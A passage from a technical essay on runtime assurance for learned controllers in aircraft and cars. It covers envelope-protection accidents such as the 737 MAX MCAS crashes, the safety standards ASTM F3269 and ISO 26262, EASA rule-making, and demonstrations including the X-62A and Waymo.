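That reading was harmless at first. But the angle at which the protection acts gets smaller as an aircraft approaches the speed of sound. By the time the A321 reached Mach 0.675, or 67.5 per cent of that speed, the limit had fallen to 4.2 degrees, below the unchanging false reading. When the co-pilot disconnected the autopilot at 08:03:52, the protection pushed the nose down. The co-pilot pulled the sidestick up to three-quarters of the way back, but the aircraft was soon descending at 4,000 feet a minute. The commander took over, pulled the sidestick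 all the way back and levelled off at about 27,000 feet, after a loss of about 4,000 feet. Meanwhile, the computers compared the three readings and rejected the only correct one because it differed from the other two.

For most of the next hour, the commander had to hold the sidestick more than halfway back to stay level. The crew's handbook had no procedure for this, so they exchanged text messages with technicians on the ground. The technicians first suggested switching off unit 3, the healthy one, but this made no difference. They then worked out that vanes 1 and 2 had probably frozen. At 08:59 the crew switched off unit 2, which put the computers into a reduced mode without the stall protection, and the aircraft flew normally again. It landed safely 50 minutes later.

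Airbus then told crews to switch off two of the three units in such a case, and the European regulator made the procedure mandatory the next day. Airbus also warned that the protection might keep lowering the nose even with the sidestick fully back. The ATSB reports that Airbus had considered similar errors in two readings when it designed the A330, but had judged a simultaneous failure of two units to be "extremely improbable". That judgment holds if units fail independently, but icing can affect several vanes at once.

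### One sensor and repeated commands on the Boeing 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward. At high angles of attack, they made the nose rise more easily than the handling requirements allowed. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which lowered the nose by turning the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. Creedy (2019) explains in *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* that MCAS was meant to make the MAX handle like its predecessors. Boeing did not class MCAS as stall protection, but it posed the same hazard as the Airbus protections because a false reading could cause it to push the nose down.

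An FAA review (2020) identified three safety issues with MCAS itself: it relied on a single angle-of-attack sensor, it could issue repeated commands after resetting, and it had too much authority over the stabiliser. Each command could turn the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees in about ten seconds. Pilots could reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but MCAS could act again five seconds after they released the switches if the angle-of-attack reading was still high. The software did not limit the total movement, so two uncorrected commands could turn the stabiliser by 5 degrees.

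On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX took off from Jakarta with a replacement sensor that read about 21 degrees too high. The captain countered MCAS more than 20 times, but the crew lost control and the aircraft hit the sea about 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board. The crew had not known that MCAS existed, and the summary of *Final Report B38M (PK-LQP) en route northeast of Jakarta Indonesia* (2019), by Indonesia's transport safety committee, KNKT, describes it as "undisclosed". The same fault had affected the previous flight, whose crew switched off the stabiliser's electric motor and reached their destination. But they did not fully report the problem, and nobody fixed it. Molloy (2019), in *Lion Air Flight 610*, notes that the investigators listed nine contributing factors, so MCAS was not the only cause.

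Boeing then told pilots to use the switches that cut off the stabiliser motor. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines crew received false readings soon after leaving Addis Ababa and used the switches. With the motor off, the crew could move the stabiliser only by turning a wheel by hand, but the aircraft was flying so fast that the force of the air made this too hard. The crew switched the motor back on, and MCAS lowered the nose again. The crew had reported a "flight control problem" before contact was lost, according to SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019*, and all 157 people on board died.

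Regulators grounded the MAX during a 20-month FAA review, as Aerospace Manufacturing and Design's *FAA approves Boeing 737 MAX return service* reports. Boeing says the redesigned MCAS acts only if both sensors agree, acts only once in response to a false reading, and never applies more input than the pilot can counter with the control column. The FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Reading Room* adds that the displays must now alert the pilots when the sensors disagree.

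Two sensors are enough for MCAS because the software can switch itself off whenever their readings conflict, and pilots can fly the MAX without it. Switching off is riskier when pilots need the protection. On Air France 447 in June 2009, ice blocked the airspeed probes, the computers turned off the stall protection, and the confused crew held the aircraft in a stall until it hit the Atlantic.

### A sound rule on a wet runway

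An interlock can also cause harm when its sensors work. After landing, an airliner raises spoilers, plates on the wings that reduce lift and put the aircraft's weight on its wheels. Thrust reversers redirect the engines' thrust forwards. Either can be deadly in flight. In 1991, a reverser opened on a Lauda Air Boeing 767 as it climbed over Thailand, and all 223 people on board died. To prevent deployment in flight, the Airbus A320 kept both devices locked until it detected that it was on the ground.

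Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw's *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (1994) gives the conditions under which the aircraft's spoilers, thrust reversers and wheel brakes would work. The spoilers would extend only if both main landing gear legs were compressed under at least 6.3 tonnes each, or if the wheels on both legs were turning faster than the equivalent of 72 knots. The reversers required both legs to be compressed. The wheel brakes had a separate condition based on wheel speed. The crew could not override the locks on the spoilers and reversers, even in an emergency.

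On 14 September 1993, the crew of Lufthansa flight 2904 approached Warsaw in heavy rain after warnings of windshear, a sudden change in wind. They added 20 knots to their speed, as their manual advised, and banked slightly to the right to counter the crosswind the tower had reported. But the wind had shifted to a tailwind of about 18 knots, above the limit of 10. The aircraft touched down fast, with its right landing gear first.

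| Seconds after first contact | Distance along the 2,800 m runway (m) | Ground speed (knots) | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 770 | 170 | The right leg compresses |
| 4 | 1,113 | 164 | The crew select full reverse thrust, but the reversers stay locked |
| 9 | 1,525 | 154 | The left leg compresses |
| 11 | 1,680 | 148 | The spoilers are fully extended |
| 14 | 1,900 | 132 | The reversers reach full power |
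| 31 | 2,800 | 72 | The aircraft leaves the runway |
| 34 | 2,890 | 58 | It hits an embankment |

The pilots believed both legs were on the ground. They tried the wheel brakes right after the first contact, but the brakes did not start working until about four seconds after the left leg compressed. The captain in the right-hand seat and one passenger died, and 68 people survived.

The rule was circular. At that speed the wings still carried much of the aircraft's weight, so the left leg did not compress. The spoilers would have removed the lift, but the rule kept them retracted until the left leg compressed. The alternative condition, based on wheel speed, did not help, because it also depended on both legs and the wheels were probably sliding on a film of water.

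The aircraft might have stayed on the runway if braking had begun at first contact, when 2,030 metres remained. Once braking did begin, the aircraft slowed at an average of 2.1 m/s². At that rate, stopping from 170 knots takes roughly 1,820 metres. The margin is small, though, and the tyres might have gripped less well at the higher speed.

The Warsaw commission nevertheless named the crew's decisions as the cause, since they could have abandoned the landing, and treated the aircraft's design as a factor in their actions. It asked Airbus to study an emergency override for the spoilers and reversers. Later A320s instead extend the spoilers partly when one landing gear leg is compressed and the pilots have selected reverse thrust. This removes some lift and helps the other leg compress. A partial response like this suits an uncertain situation better than a lock that is fully on or fully off.

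### Thrust restored to failing engines

On Scandinavian Airlines (SAS) flight 751, the automation reversed a crew command rather than blocking it, as happened at Warsaw. The aircraft, a McDonnell Douglas MD-81 with 129 people on board, left Stockholm on 27 December 1991 with clear ice on its wings. The ice broke off during take-off, and the rear engines sucked it in.

About 25 seconds into the flight, the damaged right engine began to surge, meaning that the airflow through it repeatedly broke down with loud bangs. Reducing power can stop a surge, and the captain pulled the right throttle back a little. But the aircraft had a function called automatic thrust restoration, designed for climbs in which pilots reduce power to limit noise. If an engine failed during such a climb, the function would restore the thrust needed to keep climbing. It treated a difference in power between the engines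 as a sign of engine failure and could move the throttles forward to high power.

It did so on this flight, and the surging continued. The left engine began to surge too, and both engines failed less than 80 seconds after take-off. The pilots glided to a field, where the aircraft broke into three pieces, but everybody survived.

No one at SAS, including the pilots, had known that the function existed. The Swedish investigators blamed the airline's de-icing routines and listed the hidden thrust increase and the pilots' lack of training on surges as contributing factors. Regulators responded mainly by requiring better checks for wing ice on this aircraft type.

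The engines really were producing different amounts of power, so more accurate sensors would not have helped. The same reading could indicate an engine failure, which requires more thrust, or an engine surge, which requires less. These two situations resemble the pairs in Wan and colleagues' ambiguity theorem. The function responded as if only an engine failure were possible. Giving priority to a pilot who had just pulled a throttle back would have avoided the conflict.

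### Sensors, limits and a way out

A safety layer with authority over the controls is itself a hazard, so engineers have to analyse what happens if it acts without cause as well as if it fails to act. Certification rules already require this. The ATSB classed the false pitch-down on the A330 as "hazardous", one step below catastrophic, and the guidance allowed such an event at most about once in ten million flight hours. The A330 and the closely related A340 had flown 28 million hours with one such event, so the design had met the requirement even though the event injured 119 people.

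A safety layer needs its own redundant sensors, but having more of them does not necessarily protect it better. The A321 had three angle-of-attack vanes, and its computers discarded the correct one. A check based on a different physical quantity would have been more useful than a fourth vane. The ATSB suggests that comparing the angle of attack with the tilt of the aircraft's nose could have exposed the false values on the Qantas flight. On the A321, the false reading stayed the same for about an hour and a half while the aircraft climbed, dived and changed speed, which would not happen with a working vane.

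Limits on a protection system's authority determine how much harm a false intervention can do. On the Qantas flight, the computers could command no more than about 10 degrees of elevator, and each false command lasted only a few seconds. Neither of the two functions involved could have caused this just above the ground. Below 500 feet, the stall protection acted only after two seconds of high readings, and the computers would have rejected a unit that stayed wrong for more than one second. The other function worked only at high speed. The original MCAS had no limit on its total effect, and it kept acting for as long as the false reading lasted.

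Every limit also weakens the protection in a real emergency. The two-second wait near the ground delays the response to a true stall when there is little time to recover. Designers can accept this delay if pilots are likely to notice the stall themselves, but a learned controller may not provide that backup.

Pilots also need an override that they know about, can find quickly and can use in the conditions they face. The Lufthansa crew at Warsaw had none. The crew over Spain had one but needed nearly an hour and a team of technicians to find it. The Ethiopian crew found theirs at once, but at the speed they were flying it did not leave them enough control.

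Letting pilots override envelope protection has a drawback, because the protection exists for moments when pilots are wrong. On the Airbus aircraft, pulling harder does not remove the protection, and the crew have to switch off the units that supply its data. On Boeing's redesigned MAX, the pilot can overpower MCAS with the control column. This protects better than the Airbus design against computer errors, but less well against pilot errors.

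A machine with a learned controller may have nobody on board to use either method, so the safety layer would need a routine that uses one automatically. That routine could switch off the protection by mistake, so it would need the same analysis as the rest of the layer.

### Accidents that did not happen

Envelope protection also prevents accidents, but the evidence is harder to find because a successful intervention may leave only a few seconds of unusual flight data that nobody outside the airline sees. On 20 July 2012, an Airbus A321 was approaching Paris when its speed fell without the crew noticing. The high angle-of-attack protection activated, and the aircraft was not damaged. *Undetected Decrease in Approach Speed, Triggering of High Angle of Attack Protection* (2014), from France's investigation bureau, the BEA, describes the event in ten pages. Accidents attract longer investigations,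 and the ATSB's report on the Qantas flight runs to nearly 300 pages.

Investigators may know that the protection acted, but they cannot be sure it prevented a crash, because the pilots might have recovered without it. The count of pilots saved by Auto GCAS is more convincing, since an unconscious pilot cannot pull up.

An accident near Perpignan, France, in November 2008 suggests what can happen when the protection fails. The Flight Safety Foundation recounts that water entered the angle-of-attack vanes of an Airbus A320 during rinsing three days earlier and froze at altitude, stopping two of the three vanes. The crew, unaware of this, later slowed the aircraft to check its low-speed protection. The protection did not prevent a stall, and all seven people on board died. Over Spain, a similar fault made the protection act without cause because the frozen reading was above the limit for fast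 flight. The limit is higher at low speed, so a frozen reading can stay below it while the aircraft stalls.

Working protection would probably have saved the aircraft at Perpignan. But the crew had slowed down to test it, so the accident doesn't show how often protection prevents accidents on ordinary flights. Comparing the accident rates of aircraft with and without envelope protection is also weak evidence, because aircraft with it tend to be newer and also differ in their engines, warning systems and crew training.

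Airlines could count interventions from the flight data they already record. After the incident over Spain, the BFU received similar analyses of how often vanes had frozen on earlier flights, but the airlines had used different methods, so the results were hard to combine. A count of interventions would need a common method, and someone would still have to judge how each flight would have ended without the protection.

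Justifying the stall protection on the A330 and A340 does not require a precise count of the stalls it has prevented. Only one false pitch-down caused by a single faulty unit is known in 28 million flight hours, and it killed nobody, so preventing even one fatal stall in that time would have outweighed the harm. The case for the original MCAS is much weaker, because it contributed to 346 deaths within five months and Boeing had added it to improve handling, not to prevent stalls.

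## What safety standards accept

If a safety layer can crash an aircraft, engineers must show an authority that the layer itself has had enough scrutiny before they may use it. Safety standards define how much scrutiny is enough mainly through assurance levels, which grade how rigorously developers must build and check each part of a machine.

### Assurance levels

Assessors first work out what would happen if a function failed, and the worst consequence sets the function's level. The aviation software standard DO-178C has 71 objectives for level A (the most demanding), 69 for B, 62 for C, 26 for D and none for E. The objectives also become stricter at higher levels. Tests at level C must exercise every statement in the program, and tests at level A must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself.

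An assurance level describes the work developers have done, not a measured failure rate. Learned controllers fit this system badly because many of its objectives involve tracing code to requirements.

Aviation already allows some trading between assurance levels. ARP4754A, a guideline for developing aircraft systems, covers catastrophes that can happen only if two independent functions both go wrong. Developers may then build one function to level A and the other to level C or higher, or build both to level B. A trained network that cannot meet level C therefore does not qualify, even if the other function meets level A. Runtime assurance would go further by allowing a controller with no level at all.

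### The parts that ASTM requires

The main standard for runtime assurance is ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), usually called F3269-21. ASTM, a US-based standards organisation, published the first version in 2017. The drafters wrote it for drones, though they expect parts of it to suit crewed aircraft. They call the unverified controller a "complex function", a term that covers anything that has not been through accepted aerospace assurance, such as a neural network or a component bought from the car industry.

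Four kinds of assured part surround it:

1. The input manager checks incoming data and passes on only what the other parts may trust.
2. The safety monitor watches the controller's output, the aircraft's behaviour or both, and chooses who is in control.
3. The switch carries out that choice, so that there is exactly one source of commands at any time.
4. One or more recovery functions, which are fallback controllers, keep the aircraft safe and return it to normal operation if they can.

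The input manager conditions data, for example by dropping out-of-range values, and checks dynamic consistency, which ASTM defines as comparing independently measured quantities using known models of behaviour. Such a check might have caught the false angle-of-attack readings on the Qantas A330, because they did not match the tilt of the aircraft's nose. ASTM requires the check for all data, but one of its examples only tests that a compass heading lies between 0 and 360 degrees. A range check would also have passed the false Qantas reading of 50.6 degrees, so a designer who follows the example instead of the definition gets much less protection.

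The standard requires a switch, with the output coming from either the complex function or a recovery function. A safety filter fits less neatly because it adjusts the controller's command instead of replacing it. A designer could probably describe the filter as a recovery function that receives the requested command through the input manager.

### A threshold inside the bounds

Designers have to set two limits. The aircraft is safe within the predefined bounds, and crossing them counts as a failure of the whole runtime assurance system. The trigger threshold lies inside those bounds, and the monitor activates the fallback when the aircraft or the controller's output crosses it. The space between the two limits is the recovery region.

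ASTM distinguishes three outcomes after the aircraft crosses the threshold. The fallback may bring the aircraft back inside the threshold, after which the learned controller resumes. It may hold the aircraft in the recovery region indefinitely, which is still safe. Or it may not keep the aircraft within the bounds, in which case the system has failed.

The width of the recovery region depends largely on delay. ASTM requires designers to quantify every delay from the sensor's measurement to the end of the recovery, including the time to detect the problem, choose a fallback, start it and switch to it.

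The car approaching a wall shows why the whole chain matters. The car can speed up or brake at 1 m/s², and the wall is the predefined bound. Suppose the sensor takes 0.1 seconds, the monitor 0.1, starting the fallback 0.1 and the brakes 0.2, and the learned controller holds full throttle throughout. At 3 m/s, the car covers 1.625 metres in that half-second and reaches 3.5 m/s. It then needs 6.125 metres to stop, so the threshold at that speed must be at least 7.75 metres from the wall. With no delay, 4.5 metres would be enough.

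If the designers leave out the brakes' delay and allow for only 0.3 seconds, they will set the threshold at 6.39 metres. The monitor will work as specified, but the car will hit the wall at about 1.6 m/s.

Both limits may change during operation, as a safe distance changes with speed. ASTM warns that changing limits can be imprecise and may need an extra margin.

### The coverage rule

F3269 also restricts where the learned controller may operate at all. The designer lists the conditions in which each monitor can be relied on to detect misbehaviour, and those in which each fallback can be relied on to keep the aircraft safe. With *M*₁, *M*₂ and so on for the monitors' conditions and *F*₁, *F*₂ and so on for the fallbacks', the coverage is

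(*F*₁ ∪ *F*₂ ∪ …) ∩ (*M*₁ ∪ *M*₂ ∪ …).

The designer has to calculate the set in which at least one fallback and at least one monitor work, and ensure that the system is used only inside it.

A delivery drone might have two monitors and one fallback. The first monitor uses a camera and works in daylight in winds up to 15 m/s. The second uses an infrared sensor and works at night in winds up to 8 m/s. The fallback is a landing routine that engineers have verified in winds up to 10 m/s, day or night.

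| Conditions | Working monitor | Working fallback | May the drone fly? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day, wind up to 10 m/s | yes | yes | yes |
| Day, wind 10 to 15 m/s | yes | no | no |
| Dusk, wind up to 10 m/s | no | yes | no |
| Night, wind up to 8 m/s | yes | yes | yes |
| Night, wind 8 to 10 m/s | no | yes | no |

The table stays the same even if the learned controller flies well in a 12 m/s wind. ASTM points out that coverage can consist of disconnected pieces, as it does here, where the drone is allowed to fly by day and by night but not at dusk.

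Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, who worked on the 2021 revision, explain in *ASTM F3269* that designers can deal with a gap by developing another monitor or fallback, or by forbidding operation there.

The formula does not account for whether the fallback suits the problem the monitor detects. For example, a monitor that detects low battery charge is of little use if the only fallback is a climb. Under a separate requirement, the monitor must choose a suitable recovery function.

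A harder problem is that designers choose which conditions to list. If they describe coverage only by wind and daylight, the calculation will not account for ice on the propellers, which defeats the fallback. Wheel slip was a similar omission for Jäger and colleagues' robot. The rule also requires a person or system to detect when conditions are about to leave the covered set. If the wind rises during a flight, the drone has to start landing before the wind reaches 10 m/s.

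### What the designer gets in return

If this work is done, the complex function may lack conventional assurance, but the parts around it have to meet whatever level the safety assessment sets. Nagarajan and colleagues are stricter than the standard and say the surrounding parts need the same level that the complex function would otherwise have needed. Under their rule, if a failure of the learned controller would be catastrophic, the input manager, monitor, switch and fallback all have to reach level A.

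Runtime assurance therefore requires the same standard of proof, but for the safety layer instead of the learned controller. It is useful when the safety layer is much simpler than the controller. If a company cannot build a level A fallback for a manoeuvre, it gains nothing from a network that performs the manoeuvre well.

ASTM expects runtime assurance to let manufacturers use components whose source code is unavailable, or car parts with a long service record but no aviation paperwork. It also hopes to reduce the recertification needed when the controller changes, but it aims only to "minimize" later changes to the approval, so some may still be necessary.

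The controller's own assurance can count towards the safety argument. Nagarajan and colleagues cite earlier work on autopilots for small aeroplanes in which developers could claim partial credit for whatever assurance the complex function already had. Mike Vukas, a software specialist at the FAA, contributed one of the standard's examples, an autopilot that continues to learn in flight, with a human pilot as a second backup behind the automatic fallback.

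### Splitting a requirement in a road vehicle

Car makers use ISO 26262, the international standard for the functional safety of road vehicles. Its safety levels range from A, the least demanding, to D, the most. Below A is QM (quality management), for which ordinary good engineering is enough. Assessors choose the level based on how severe the injuries could be, how often the car is in a situation where they could occur, and how easily people could control the outcome. A fault that suddenly applies full steering at motorway speed is rated D because the injuries could be fatal, motorway driving is common, and few drivers could recover.

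A developer may split a level D requirement between two elements, a method called decomposition. The permitted pairs are C with A, B with B, and D with QM. The last pair resembles runtime assurance. If the requirement is that the car must not drive into an obstacle, the developer can assign it to a learned planner at QM and to a monitor with its own brake command at D.

The method requires each element to satisfy the original requirement by itself, so the monitor cannot depend on the planner to handle the difficult part. The elements also have to be sufficiently independent, so the developer must look for any single fault that could make both fail and any fault in one that could spread to the other. If the developer cannot show sufficient independence, both elements have to meet level D.

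ISO 26262's independence requirement is stricter than the wording of F3269, which only recommends separating the parts from one another. The practical difference may be smaller, because the aviation safety assessment includes its own search for common causes. But ISO 26262 is explicit that the planner loses its QM rating if it is not independent of the monitor. The two are not independent if, for example, a single camera network supplies the obstacle list to both. A separate lidar check makes the claim of independence more plausible.

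### Failures in which nothing has broken

ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions, but a network that overlooks a white lorry may be running as its developers built it, on working hardware. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers the hazards that remain when a function works as designed but is not good enough for the situation. Developers sort situations by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous, then try to shrink the known hazardous group by improving or restricting the function, and the unknown hazardous group by searching for new cases. A monitor can help with both, but it needs the same analysis because its sensors can also work as designed and still be inadequate, as a lidar can be in haze.

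ISO/PAS 8800, from 2024, extends both standards to AI in road vehicles. Developers have to argue that an AI component is safe enough, using evidence about its requirements, training data, tests and behaviour after release. The document treats monitors and redundancy as ways to make up for a model's known weaknesses, so they are only part of the argument.

UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous vehicles and other products first published in 2020, does not prescribe an architecture. The developer writes a safety case, and an independent assessor checks whether it is complete and well supported. A learned planner behind a verified checker is acceptable if the case shows why the checker would still work when the planner fails. This gives developers freedom, but the standard has no coverage formula or table of permitted pairs to settle a dispute.

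ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report, offers guidance for machines in general but sets no requirements. It classifies AI by how a machine uses it and by how far existing safety standards can be applied to it. It describes designs in which a conventional supervisor keeps the AI within limits or the machine switches to a backup that contains no AI. It also notes that AI outside a safety function can affect that function indirectly. A learned controller does this whenever its behaviour changes how often the safety layer has to act.

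### A controller that constantly needs rescuing

That indirect effect is the basis of a serious objection to accepting any controller as long as its safety layer is verified. If a controller heads for danger every few minutes, the safety layer must repeatedly intervene close to the machine's limits, where a gust of wind or an error in the model can make the fallback fail.

If a fallback fails in one rescue out of 10,000 and the controller needs rescuing once every 1,000 hours, the machine will have an accident about once every ten million hours. With the same safety layer, the machine will have an accident about once every 1,000 hours if the controller needs rescuing ten times an hour.

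The number of calls to the safety layer can still matter for the physical side of a recovery, because no assurance level guarantees that the brakes will grip. It is less of a concern for faults in the layer's software, since level A parts under F3269 are supposed to be fit for continuous use.

ASTM recommends that designers set an acceptable rate of false alarms, prevent frequent switching, and not use runtime assurance as a substitute for good design of the complex function. The standard marks these recommendations with "should" and uses "shall" for binding requirements. The closest binding requirements are that switching must not cause harmful jolts and that the recovery must keep the aircraft within its bounds. A controller that constantly triggers the recovery could therefore comply with the standard as written.

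ISO 26262 answers this indirectly, because the planner in the D and QM pair still has to meet the safety requirement, if only to an ordinary standard. UL 4600 is more useful here because it calls for developers to define safety performance indicators, which measure whether an assumption in the safety case still holds. A natural indicator is the number of rescues per hour. If the safety case assumes one rescue per 1,000 hours and the fleet records twenty in the same time, the argument no longer supports the claim, even if nobody has been hurt.

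The general industrial standard IEC 61508 has the firmest rule. It separates safety functions needed no more than once a year from those needed more often. It measures the first group by how likely a function is to fail when needed, and the second by dangerous failures per hour. The standard also bars developers from claiming that a control system not built as a safety system fails dangerously less often than once in 100,000 hours. They therefore cannot justify a weak safety layer by claiming that an unassured controller, however good, will rarely need it.

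Any limit on how often the fallback may take over also weakens the case for letting a company retrain its controller without new safety checks. The fallback may be as safe as before, but the retrained controller may trigger it more often. The company would at least have to measure that rate again before release.

### Where aviation regulators stood in late 2026

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is writing rules for AI in aviation, partly because the EU's AI Act requires them. It published its first formal proposal, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025. The comment period closed in March 2026, and in September *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported that EASA had not yet responded to the comments. A second proposal will adapt the general rules to particular areas of aviation.

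The first proposal covers AI that assists people or works alongside them. According to 120magl's *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, an article on a website about drone rules, the proposal excludes systems that could fail catastrophically and systems that keep learning in service. If assessors apply the exclusion for catastrophic failure to the learned controller alone, a network flying an airliner is excluded regardless of its safety layer. If they apply it to the controller and safety layer together, a good enough layer could make the network eligible. The article's example of a learned taxiing system includes fallback procedures, but taxiing is much less dangerous than flight.

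EASA does accept the underlying principle for software tools used on the ground. In a paper for a September 2026 conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) wrote that an AI tool may not need qualification if its outputs are fully and independently verified. If people rely on the output without such a check, the tool needs qualification in proportion to the risk. However, a flight controller cannot wait for the check to finish, as a tool's user usually can.

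In June 2026 the agency released a concept paper, Proposed Issue 03, which adds reinforcement learning and "advanced automation", where a human may supervise remotely or be absent (EASA, 2026). Comments were due by 12 August. Such papers are not binding, but EASA stated in its 2023 AI roadmap that it was already applying the first two papers to certification projects through special conditions, which are requirements written for one particular design.

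*When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog summary of the new paper's opening chapters, describes two proposals relevant to safety layers. The first is an independent "operational oversight system" that would imitate a watchful human supervisor where no human is watching. This is much broader than comparing a command with a threshold, and may be hard for any system simple enough to verify. The second would lower the required assurance level by one step for AI that makes operations safer overall, but never for the most catastrophic failures.

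EASA's framework also includes safety risk mitigation. When the agency introduced it, EASA's Soudain told Aviation Week in *Certifying Artificial Intelligence Is Key To Automating Air Mobility* that the agency expected developers would sometimes be unable to fully meet the requirements for training or explaining a model. This is close to the trade-off in F3269, but at that stage mitigation consisted of assessing and reducing whatever risk remained. In the 2026 paper, according to the blog, the same part of the framework covers managing automation that runs with little or no human oversight.

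The technical standard meant to support such rules is also unfinished. EUROCAE, a European body for aviation electronics standards, and the US-based SAE are writing ED-324/ARP6983 on developing and assuring systems that use machine learning. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page lists it as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. A separate study of what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning is due in June 2027. The joint standard is mainly about building trustworthy learned components, so it complements F3269, which is for components that developers cannot assure in the usual way. A manufacturer might use the joint standard to make the safety layer's interventions rare, and F3269 to make sure they are safe when they happen.

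In the United States, there is no public sign that the FAA has accepted F3269 as a general means of compliance, a method that applicants may use to show that a design meets the rules. The standard noted in 2021 that no accepted formal guidance existed for certifying commercial drones with complex functions. Several FAA staff helped with the revision, but their participation does not commit the agency to accepting it. The FAA prefers to learn from individual projects, and it records in issue papers how each applicant will deal with a novel feature. A manufacturer can therefore propose F3269 for a particular aircraft but must persuade the FAA that the standard is adequate for that design.

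## Learned controllers now running behind safety layers

Learned controllers already steer test aircraft and thousands of cars, although regulators are still working out how to approve them. The aircraft projects have described their safety layers in more detail, but most of the operating experience comes from cars.

### A taxiing aircraft with several monitors

Collins Aerospace, an avionics manufacturer, built a taxiing demonstration for the Assured Autonomy program of DARPA, the US defence research agency. A neural network uses camera images to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline of the runway or taxiway, and the steering follows that estimate. According to *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020), the safety layer has to keep the aircraft on the pavement without stopping it unnecessarily on the runway.

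The layer estimates the same distance with conventional algorithms:

- The GPS monitor adds up the velocities that GPS reports. It is the preferred source.
- The vision monitor looks for the painted line with ordinary edge detection. It takes over if GPS is missing or less accurate.
- The inertial monitor adds up measured accelerations, and serves when the other two are unavailable.

A selector picks the most trustworthy estimate. A contingency manager then commands normal speed, slow speed or a halt, depending on where the aircraft is and where it would stop. Slowing down shortens the stopping distance and gives the network and the monitors time to improve their estimates. Engineers generated the selector and the manager from formal specifications, with proofs of correctness.

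Another monitor checks whether the camera image resembles the training data. Such detectors miss many errors, but Collins uses this one only to help decide when the aircraft may recover from a slow or halt command.

The team deliberately tested badly trained networks. One was trained only on morning images and tested at four in the afternoon, and another was trained only on afternoon images and tested at noon. The monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe in both cases. Cofer gives no figures for how far the aircraft strayed or how often it stopped needlessly, so the demonstration shows that the design can work but not how reliably.

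The three monitors are also not fully independent. The vision monitor and the network both depend on camera images, so glare could mislead both. The vision estimate resets the GPS position, and the inertial monitor starts from whichever of the other two estimates is better, so one bad vision estimate could affect all three.

Cofer asks whether engineers can always define monitors and backups that are easier to verify than the network. Taxiing is a favourable case because the danger depends mostly on one distance and the aircraft can stop. Improving the network also helps, because the backup has to take over less often. In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020) searched a flight simulator for conditions that made a Boeing taxiing network stray, and used the failures to retrain it. Boeing has also demonstrated machine-learned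 taxiing on a Cessna Caravan in a project with EASA, as Warwick reports in *Boeing Assesses AI Certifiability In Automated Taxiing, Runway Safety*.

### A fighter flown by learned agents

The X-62A is a two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force modified to imitate other aircraft. Agents trained by reinforcement learning began flying it in December 2022, and in September 2023 they flew mock dogfights against a human pilot in another F-16. DARPA announced in April 2024 that the two aircraft had come within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour.

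The agents' commands go through a research flight control system. If the aircraft crosses preset limits, that system disengages and returns control to the ordinary F-16 control laws and a safety pilot. DARPA said the pilots on board never had to switch off the agents during the dogfights. In its announcement, it did not say who won or how often the system had disengaged automatically.

The X-62A team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 flights. Few aircraft programmes could change software that quickly under conventional approval, so this is good evidence that a protective layer speeds up experiments. It is weaker evidence that the layer keeps the aircraft safe, because trained pilots were watching throughout and could have compensated for a gap in the automatic limits.

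Smaller projects put similar safety layers around networks for other tasks. *Demonstrating Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Inspection* (2024) used drones to stand in for spacecraft that inspect one another. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis* (2022) worked out the safety constraints for a neural autopilot that flies in formation. The autopilot's safety layer prevents collisions and keeps the aircraft inside a permitted area.

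### Collision-avoidance tables turned into networks

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its designers first computed the best advice for a grid of possible encounters and stored the results in a large table. Neural networks came later, and Mehmood and colleagues adapted them for their simulated F-16s. Katz et al. (2025) count ACAS X, the family that includes ACAS Xu, among the systems that regulators have validated and accepted.

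The table needs a lot of memory for a small aircraft's computer. Julian and colleagues showed in *Policy Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2016) that neural networks could approximate it using about a thousandth of the memory. But an approximation can give different advice from the table, and nobody can test every encounter.

Researchers have therefore tried to prove safety properties of the networks. Genin, Papusha and colleagues report in *Formal Verification of Neural Network Controllers for Collision-Free Flight* that Guy Katz and others verified about 50 such properties. One is that the network should not raise an alert about a distant intruder that is much slower than its own aircraft. Genin and colleagues add that proofs about single decisions do not rule out a collision, because the effects of many decisions accumulate.

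Such checks find mistakes. Cofer (2023) describes a formal analysis of a different collision-avoidance network, from Boeing. The aircraft always turned away from a dangerously close intruder flying in the same direction, but it did not turn away from an oncoming intruder at the minimum distance.

The original table can serve as a fallback. In *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* (2021), Damour, de Grancey and colleagues divide the possible encounters into small regions and try to prove that the network's advice agrees with the table's throughout each one. The system uses the network where the proof succeeds and keeps the relevant part of the table where it fails. In flight, the switch only has to look up the region, not check the network's answer. However, the proofs apply to one fixed network, so engineers can't freely retrain it. The network also inherits any mistakes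 in the table. These hybrids are still research designs, and the system that regulators accepted uses tables.

### How car makers check a learned driver

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes the system behind the largest driverless taxi service in the United States. One part of a large learned model combines camera, lidar and radar data to describe the scene, including the objects in it. Another part, trained with Google's Gemini, interprets unusual scenes from camera images. A decoder uses the output of both to predict what other road users will do and to generate possible paths for the car. The cars themselves run smaller models that Waymo trains to imitate the large one.

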